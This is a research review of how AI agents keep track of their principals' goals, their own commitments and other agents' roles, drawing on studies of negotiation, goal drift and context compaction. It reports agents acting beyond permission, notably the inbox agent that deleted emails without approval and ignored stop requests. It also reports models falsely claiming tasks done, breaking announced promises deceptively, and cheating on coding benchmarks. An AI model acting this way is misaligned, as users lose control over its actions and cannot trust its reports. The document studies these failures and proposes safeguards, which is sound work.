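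A better control would make the right answer depend on the speaker. Suppose Ann says her favourite colour is green and Bob says his is blue, and then one of them asks the assistant to choose a cover for their notebook. The experimenter could keep every word the same and change only who makes the request. If the assistant chose green for both, it would be ignoring the speaker, and if it consistently gave each person the other's colour, it would be mixing them up.

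## Do models keep other agents' goals apart from their own?

When an AI agent bargains or cooperates with other agents, it has to keep track of itself as well as them. It needs to represent what the others want and know while still acting for its principal, the person or company it works for.

Suppose Ann's agent is buying a bicycle from Bob's agent. Ann will pay at most $100, Bob will accept no less than $80, and each agent initially knows only its own side's limit. If Bob's agent reveals his $80 minimum and Ann's agent replies that it can't sell the bicycle for less than $80, Ann's agent has made a binding error by treating Bob's limit as its own. If Bob's agent opens at $130 and Ann's agent concludes that Bob would never accept $100, Ann's agent has made an inference error. Ann's agent makes a use error if it correctly notes that her limit is $100 but then agrees to pay $110.

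Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate like this over real electronics, vehicles and property. Depending on the model, buyers exceeded their budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, and sellers sold below wholesale cost in 0.31% to 7.91%. Some budgets were deliberately set too low for any acceptable deal, so the right move was to walk away. The rates don't show whether an agent had lost track of its limit or knew it and agreed anyway.

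Some buyers also paid more than the list price. This typically happened when the buyer had money to spare and told the seller its budget, despite instructions not to. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. Both agents seem to have known whose budget it was, so this looks like a use error, in which the buyer failed to act on its goal of paying as little as possible.

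### Echoing

In a stranger failure, an agent starts to talk as if it were its partner. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in more than 2,500 conversations between a customer agent and a seller agent about hotel bookings, car sales or business supplies. Each agent had its own role, private instructions and tools, and saw only the other's messages. In one conversation, the hotel's agent quoted $160 a night, and the customer's agent replied that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else.

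The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer agent against three sellers. GPT-4o judged whether either agent had taken on the other's role, and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample. The rates varied widely between models and, for some models, between kinds of transaction:

| Customer agent's model | Echoing across the three kinds of transaction |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
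| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

The differences between models are more reliable than the rates, which vary with the judge. On one sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations, while three other judges flagged 38% to 46%. The rates are also a poor guide to current models, because all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since the small Llama-3.1-8B echoed in only 11.5% of conversations.

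Echoing was rarer when the agents played a doctor and a patient. Most models never echoed in these conversations, but Llama-3.1-8B did in 30% of them.

Echoing usually began late, at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its role may fade as the conversation grows. But most of these conversations ended within ten turns, so the agents were also closing the deal in the late turns. Confirming a booking is the hotel's job, and in several published examples the customer's agent began echoing at that point. Adding longer small talk before the bargaining would help show whether echoing depends on the length of the conversation or on closing the deal.

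The researchers tried four remedies:

- **More reasoning:** models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't. Low, medium and high effort gave almost identical results.
- **Clearer instructions:** telling the agent that it represented only the customer helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60%.
- **Reminders:** adding the role to the agent's earlier messages every few turns often made the confusion worse. The reminders also leaked into the conversation.
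- **Stating the role in every reply:** this brought echoing down to about 9%. The test left out the Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates, so the improvement is smaller than a comparison with the overall average would suggest.

The agents completed the transaction in 93% of the conversations, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. A company that only counted completed bookings would therefore miss the echoing.

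### Lost track, or following a habit?

One customer agent gave its name as John Smith, and after the hotel's agent confirmed the booking, it replied, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" It had addressed the hotel's agent by its own customer's name, which looks like a binding error. A tendency to agree might make an agent accept the hotel's price too easily, but it would not explain why the agent welcomed its partner to the hotel.

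Other cases are less clear. In one, a car dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a backup camera. The customer's agent replied that it could "include" the camera and keep the total at $35,000. It was talking like a dealer, but its price was $1,000 below the dealer's, so it may still have been pursuing the customer's goal. The judge counted both conversations as echoing, although only the first is good evidence that the agent had mixed up the two parties.

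A habit of serving customers would explain more than a habit of agreeing would. Chat models mostly learn to assist people who want something, and customer agents echoed more often than seller agents did. Such a habit could override a role that the model still represents correctly. In one case that is closer to a use error, OpenAI's o3 described itself in its reasoning as a customer agent, then sent the seller a detailed sales proposal.

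Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, relabelled the transcript for each agent, marking its own messages "self" and the other agent's "partner", without changing the words or their order. Normally, a program might show both agents one transcript with fixed speaker labels. Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of the ordinary conversations between a client and an adviser, depending on the pair of models, and in none of the relabelled ones. A language model acting as judge still flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations.

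Relabelling a transcript shouldn't change how agreeable a model is, so much of the echoing in this experiment probably came from confusion about who had said what. But the hotel and car agents each already had their own version of the conversation, and many echoed anyway, so poor labels don't seem to be the only cause of echoing.

A direct test would pause the conversation just after an agent echoes and ask whom it represents, what that person wants and what the partner wants. If the agent swapped the two goals, that would point to a binding error. Correct answers would point to a use error. Luo and Laban did something similar by repeatedly asking client agents about their concerns, emotions and motivations. When they relabelled the transcript, the answers mostly stayed closer to the original ones, although DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable improvement. But the researchers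 measured only how far the answers had moved from the original ones, not whether they had moved towards the adviser's goals.

### One writer or two agents?

One model can also write both sides of a conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this with two separate agents, each given only its own character's goals and secrets. In a third version, each agent also received the other character's private information. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

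The single writer did significantly better than the agents with private information. In a cooperative task, where two characters had to find a mutual friend, letting the agents see each other's information closed most of the gap. It didn't do so in bargaining, where the single writer's characters always reached a deal, while separate agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

The success of the model that wrote both characters is weak evidence that it kept their goals apart. It could have made either character give in to reach an agreement, and blending their goals would only have made this easier. Training GPT-3.5 on such scripts improved it only to a limited extent when it later had to act as one of two separate agents.

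### Reading one's own wishes into the other side

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's own goals distort its beliefs about its partner's goals. In 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts, each side had a private table showing how many points each of five issues was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome.

The agents reached agreement 96% of the time, but in 77% of the deals they missed the best outcome on the issue where they had no conflict. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well. When asked which issue mattered most to the partner, the agents were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

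The researchers then gave finished transcripts to a model in the role of an outsider with its own stake in such deals. They varied only the outsider's points table. The model identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when the table matched the negotiator's priorities, but 51.6% of the time when the table reversed them. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by only about 5 percentage points.

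So the reader's own preferences influenced its account of the negotiator's. This could be a binding error, in which the model reports its own top priority as the negotiator's, or an inference error, in which the model assumes that others share its preferences when it has little evidence about theirs. Researchers could tell the two apart by having the negotiator state its top priority outright, which should eliminate an inference error but might not eliminate a binding error. The experiment used only one model as the reader and never tested it without preferences of its own.

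More encouragingly, when an agent was asked what its partner thought the agent's top priority was, its answer matched the partner's actual answer 72.5% of the time, though the partner was right only 51.2% of the time. So in at least 21% of cases, the agent correctly attributed a mistaken belief to its partner even though its own table contained the true answer. But the same model answered for both sides, so some of these matches may only reflect its reading the transcript the same way twice.

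### Knowing what the other side wants and not using it

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's preferences to neither agent, one of them or both, and ran 100 negotiations for each version. In the table, 0 is the point at which a side should walk away and 1 is its ideal deal:

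| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The fall in the seller's score is small enough to be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is less likely to be.

In their written reasoning, agents with the list often identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, which suggests that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Sellers then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting much in return. This is mostly a use error, since the seller correctly attributed those wishes to the buyer but still failed to bargain for itself.

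A general habit of agreeing can't explain this, because the same model, when playing the buyer, tended to move against what the seller wanted. A habit of serving customers is a better explanation, and would also help explain why customer agents so often start talking like sellers.

Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides had the list, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Riemer and colleagues argue in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that a model's understanding of a partner is poor evidence that it will respond well to that partner, and the sellers' results support this.

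### A separate record for each agent

One way to prevent mix-ups is to store what the model has worked out about each agent separately. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) does this for games with several players, keeping a separate set of hypotheses and scores for each player. A language model proposes hypotheses about another player's strategy, goals or skill, such as that the player never cooperates. It predicts what the player would do if each hypothesis were true, and the system scores the hypotheses by comparing these predictions with what the player does. When the model proposes new hypotheses, its input includes the highest-scoring earlier ones.

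The software therefore does part of the binding. Evidence about one player can't change another player's scores, as long as the system correctly identifies who made each move. But the model can still propose a bad hypothesis, or fail to use a good one when it chooses its own move.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) applies a similar idea to negotiation. At each decision, the agent records its beliefs about the other side, its own planned action and the reaction it expects. Without extra training, a model with 4 billion parameters could often work out what the other side wanted, but was much worse at predicting what the other side would do. Recording beliefs about the other side would not fix that weakness, because the model would already have matched the right goals to the right party.

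### When agents share a goal

Agents can also fail when nobody's goals conflict. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using Anthropic's Claude models.

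In the main example, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point.

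Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing sick patients and try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically explained 84% of it. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

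Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped in most models. Adding a written safety specification helped more reliably. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work.

This was probably not a binding failure, in the sense of confusing one agent's goal with another's, because all the agents worked towards the same goals and knew what they were. No agent was responsible for checking the complete program until the researchers gave the job to a lead. The lead's success therefore shows that assigning a responsibility can help, but not that the agents had previously attributed it to the wrong colleague.

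Researchers could test binding directly in teams with a named lead. After a run, they could ask each agent who was responsible for the safety of the complete program. An agent that named the wrong colleague would have made a binding error. An agent that named the lead, but had found a fault and never reported it, would have made a use error.

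## Do models keep track of their own commitments?

If Ann asks an assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees, it has a commitment of its own to track. A model also takes on a commitment when it announces a plan or accepts an instruction such as "delete nothing until I confirm".

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, write a commitment as

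c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩,

which means that the agent A owes the person y the action α once the condition φ holds. Here the assistant owes Ann a booking once the agenda is final. If it books the room immediately, it has lost the condition. If it drops the booking because Bob says he doesn't need a room, it may have attached the promise to the wrong person.

Binding is only part of keeping a commitment. The text containing the promise must still be available, and the model must recognise the promise as its own. A model that gets all of this right can still act against the promise, which is a use error.

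Better tracking can't help a model keep a promise that was impossible from the start. For example, if a user asks for a reminder tomorrow, an assistant that runs only when the user writes to it can't keep a promise to send one. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave five models 293 requests of this kind. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models promised something impossible, or falsely reported it as done, in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

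### Recognising its own words

Chat software labels the model's earlier messages with their speaker, so a model seldom needs another way to recognise them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can also recognise their own words without relying on the label. The model read a short sentence and gave the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced this answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

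Lindsey then repeated the test after adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the sentence, before the forced answer. The vector was the difference between the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and its average activations for other words. With the vector added, the model often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the forced answer did not have this effect, and a vector for an unrelated word had a weaker effect. So the model was checking the word against something it had computed before the answer, as well as rereading the conversation.

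The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were more likely than the other models to stop disowning the word, and in Opus 4.1 the effect was strongest just past the middle layer. Lindsey suggests, but did not test, that an attention head may compare the word in the model's response with the word the model was about to produce. This comparison would resemble a lookback.

Lindsey warns that the study used few prompts, that models never encounter injected vectors in training, and that the vectors may carry other meanings. The study also leaves open how far models bind such internal states to the assistant, as distinct from the user or other characters. The ability is also unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time under the best conditions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and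 Mahowald, 2026) repeated that test on large open models, which could often detect that something was wrong but not identify the concept, and guessed common words like "apple".

An inserted promise is also harder to recognise than a random word, because the model might well have made it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's turn. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on how the researchers made them, and never disowned text it had written. With more explicit prompting, it recognised 95% of one kind of insertion.

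Opus 4.5 often went back to its original preference without noticing the inserted text, including in 28% of trials where that text was a complete earlier reply. Models that noticed more insertions were hardly more likely to resist them (r = 0.08). A model that abandons a forged promise may therefore just disagree with it, without having noticed that it was forged.

Models also rely on cues that have little to do with memory. Wang and colleagues found that, in long coding sessions, GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work as its own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the work, including most of its own successes. Some of Opus 4.5's apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags in the transcripts. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the prompt told Llama-3.1-70B to look for abrupt changes of style, a cue that any outside reader could use.

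### Drifting away from a goal

Early chatbots gradually stopped following their instructions in long conversations. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) illustrates this drift with GPT-3.5 and suggests that fading attention causes it. The models whose attention it measured gave less weight to the system message as the conversation grew. Artificially increasing that weight made them drift less but somewhat reduced their performance.

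Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift in agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. The system message told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles argued for the other goal. Their main score was

drift = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, and φ_e is the share under pressure. An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

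When the system message simply stated the goal, four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling them the stated goal was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

The agents had more trouble with a temporary goal, when they had to pursue profits until the fund reached a target and then switch to reducing emissions. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when more than 90,000 tokens came before it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. All the models were worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones.

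To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour, and that distance from the instruction mattered less. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

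At the end of the hardest version, which combined the switch with outside pressure, the researchers also asked the agents to state their goal. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that departed from its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent that names the temporary goal as its final one may have bound its goals to the wrong stages of the task, or the emails may have persuaded it. An agent that names the right goal but buys the wrong shares has made a use error.

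Later models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. But when they gave other models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

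A model can also keep pursuing a goal after its instructions change. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system message halfway through an interaction, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning continued with the old goal. Sonnet switched reliably to the new goal when it could reason first. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Storytelling is harder still, because the model has to stay consistent with everything it has already established. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), GPT-5.2 did best of six models, but only 42% of its stories reached 20 turns without a violation. The most common failure was contradicting facts, so a large part of the problem was keeping track of the story's world.

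### Conditions lost in summaries

Models retrieve information less well from the middle of a long text, but they can also lose an instruction altogether. When a conversation nears the maximum length a model can handle, the software usually has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary says that the agent is cleaning up Ann's inbox but omits that she wants to approve every deletion, the agent can't know that it needs her approval.

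Something like this apparently happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her post, reproduced by Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent started deleting emails in bulk and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it.

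The cause is not fully settled. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to Yue. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages.

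*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the approval condition.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The models never broke a rule that was in their context, but they broke 30% after compaction replaced the context with a summary. To test whether omitting the rule caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back.

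How often rules were broken depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction mainly affected rules specific to one company, which the model knows only from the conversation. It had little effect on rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and longer ones preserved the rules more often.

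Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same problem in stronger models on long programming tasks. Each task had three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of them on average and the tenth about two, even though the software prompted the models to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The cheating in these experiments began before the first summary, so the lost rules didn't cause it.

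Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from real coding sessions. The next summary left out 6% of feature requests, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They argue that an agent can often recover what it is building from its files, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would not detect these omissions.

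### Promises to particular people

Few studies test directly whether a model keeps a promise to a particular person. The closest, by Wei and colleagues, uses a simulated workplace chat. Alice asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, and the software inserts the assistant's promise so the wording is always the same. Someone then cancels the request, and later the condition comes true. Under the study's rule, only Alice, a person she names or someone authorised by company policy can release the assistant from its promise, so a manager can't do so just by outranking her.

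The table shows how often six models went wrong when their instructions didn't explain this rule. The last column counts only cases in which the model didn't ask Alice first:

| Model | Dropped, though nobody cancelled | Carried out after Alice cancelled | Dropped after a colleague or bot cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
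| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The first column matters because a model that forgets most of its promises will also seem to obey everyone who cancels one. This explains Llama's results. The column somewhat overstates forgetting because one type of request left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, and some models responded by requesting it.

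Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. It still associated the promise with Alice but had lost track of the fact that she had released it from that promise. This resembles the earlier failures to update the contents of a box, except that here the model had explicitly confirmed the change.

The larger models had a different problem. When a colleague directly told them to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol either lacked a rule about who may cancel a request or didn't apply it. When given a paragraph explaining the rule, it checked with Alice in 98% of cases where someone else tried to cancel. The paragraph didn't mention Alice, so the model must already have been tracking that it had made the promise to her, and not have made the binding error of attaching the promise to the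 colleague.

Five of the six models also failed when Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead. Without the policy, they obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

### Promises broken knowingly

A model can also break a promise that it remembers. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models play simple games in which players announced a move before making one. The models departed from the announced move in about 57% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers tested every combination of announcements, so the models presumably hadn't chosen these promises themselves, which may partly explain why they broke them.

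A model that breaks a promise without mentioning it may still have kept track of it. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models write a private plan before each announcement. When the models later broke their word, they had usually planned to do so before making the announcement. In the games with the most deception, this was true in more than 90% of cases. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, so even an agent that keeps perfect track of promises can misjudge whether its partner will keep one.

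### Ledgers, reminders and outside checks

One remedy is a written ledger of promises. Wei and colleagues gave five of their models a tool for recording whom each promise was owed to and whether it was still open, and showed them the ledger after every message. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never carried out a cancelled promise. The second and third columns count promises that a model carried out after Alice, or someone she had named, cancelled them. The others show overall accuracy, which also required telling Alice about certain cancellations:

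| Model | Carried out, no ledger | Carried out, ledger | Accuracy, policy only | Accuracy, ledger only | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 0% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

The ledger largely solved the problem of forgotten cancellations. Without the policy, however, the models recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them in 42% to 85% of cases, and then acted on those entries. Using the ledger and the policy together worked best in every model, though only GPT-6 Luna's improvement over the policy alone was clearly larger than chance.

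The ledger's contents also matter. When the researchers gave Gemma a note that named whom the promise was owed to, but not whether it was still open, Gemma carried out cancelled promises more often (74%, up from 53%). When the note also recorded the cancellation, the rate fell to 32%. The longest of these conversations had only 29 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would maintain a ledger over weeks of work.

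Reminders have had mixed results. They often made role confusion worse when agents negotiated with each other. In the inbox experiment, repeating a condition like Ann's once after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. Chen got better results by keeping the rule out of the summary and reinserting its original wording after every compaction. Violations fell from 30% to zero in all seven models, and the method added only about 47 tokens. Someone still has to identify which sentences are rules and remove a rule when the person who set it changes their mind.

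Checks outside the model can catch a bad promise before the user sees it. Tang and colleagues built a checker that compares each promise with the tools the assistant has. If the promise is impossible, or the model hasn't called the tool it needs, the checker has the model rewrite the reply. This removed more failures than strict instructions did and caused fewer unnecessary refusals. When the models had no tools, telling them at what times they could run nearly halved the small models' failures, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler and didn't use it.

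An email program that deletes nothing without a person's approval would be a stronger check for an inbox like Yue's. Compaction couldn't remove that requirement, because the program would enforce it without relying on the model's memory. But a developer has to build such a check in advance, so it wouldn't cover a promise the assistant makes to Ann in passing.
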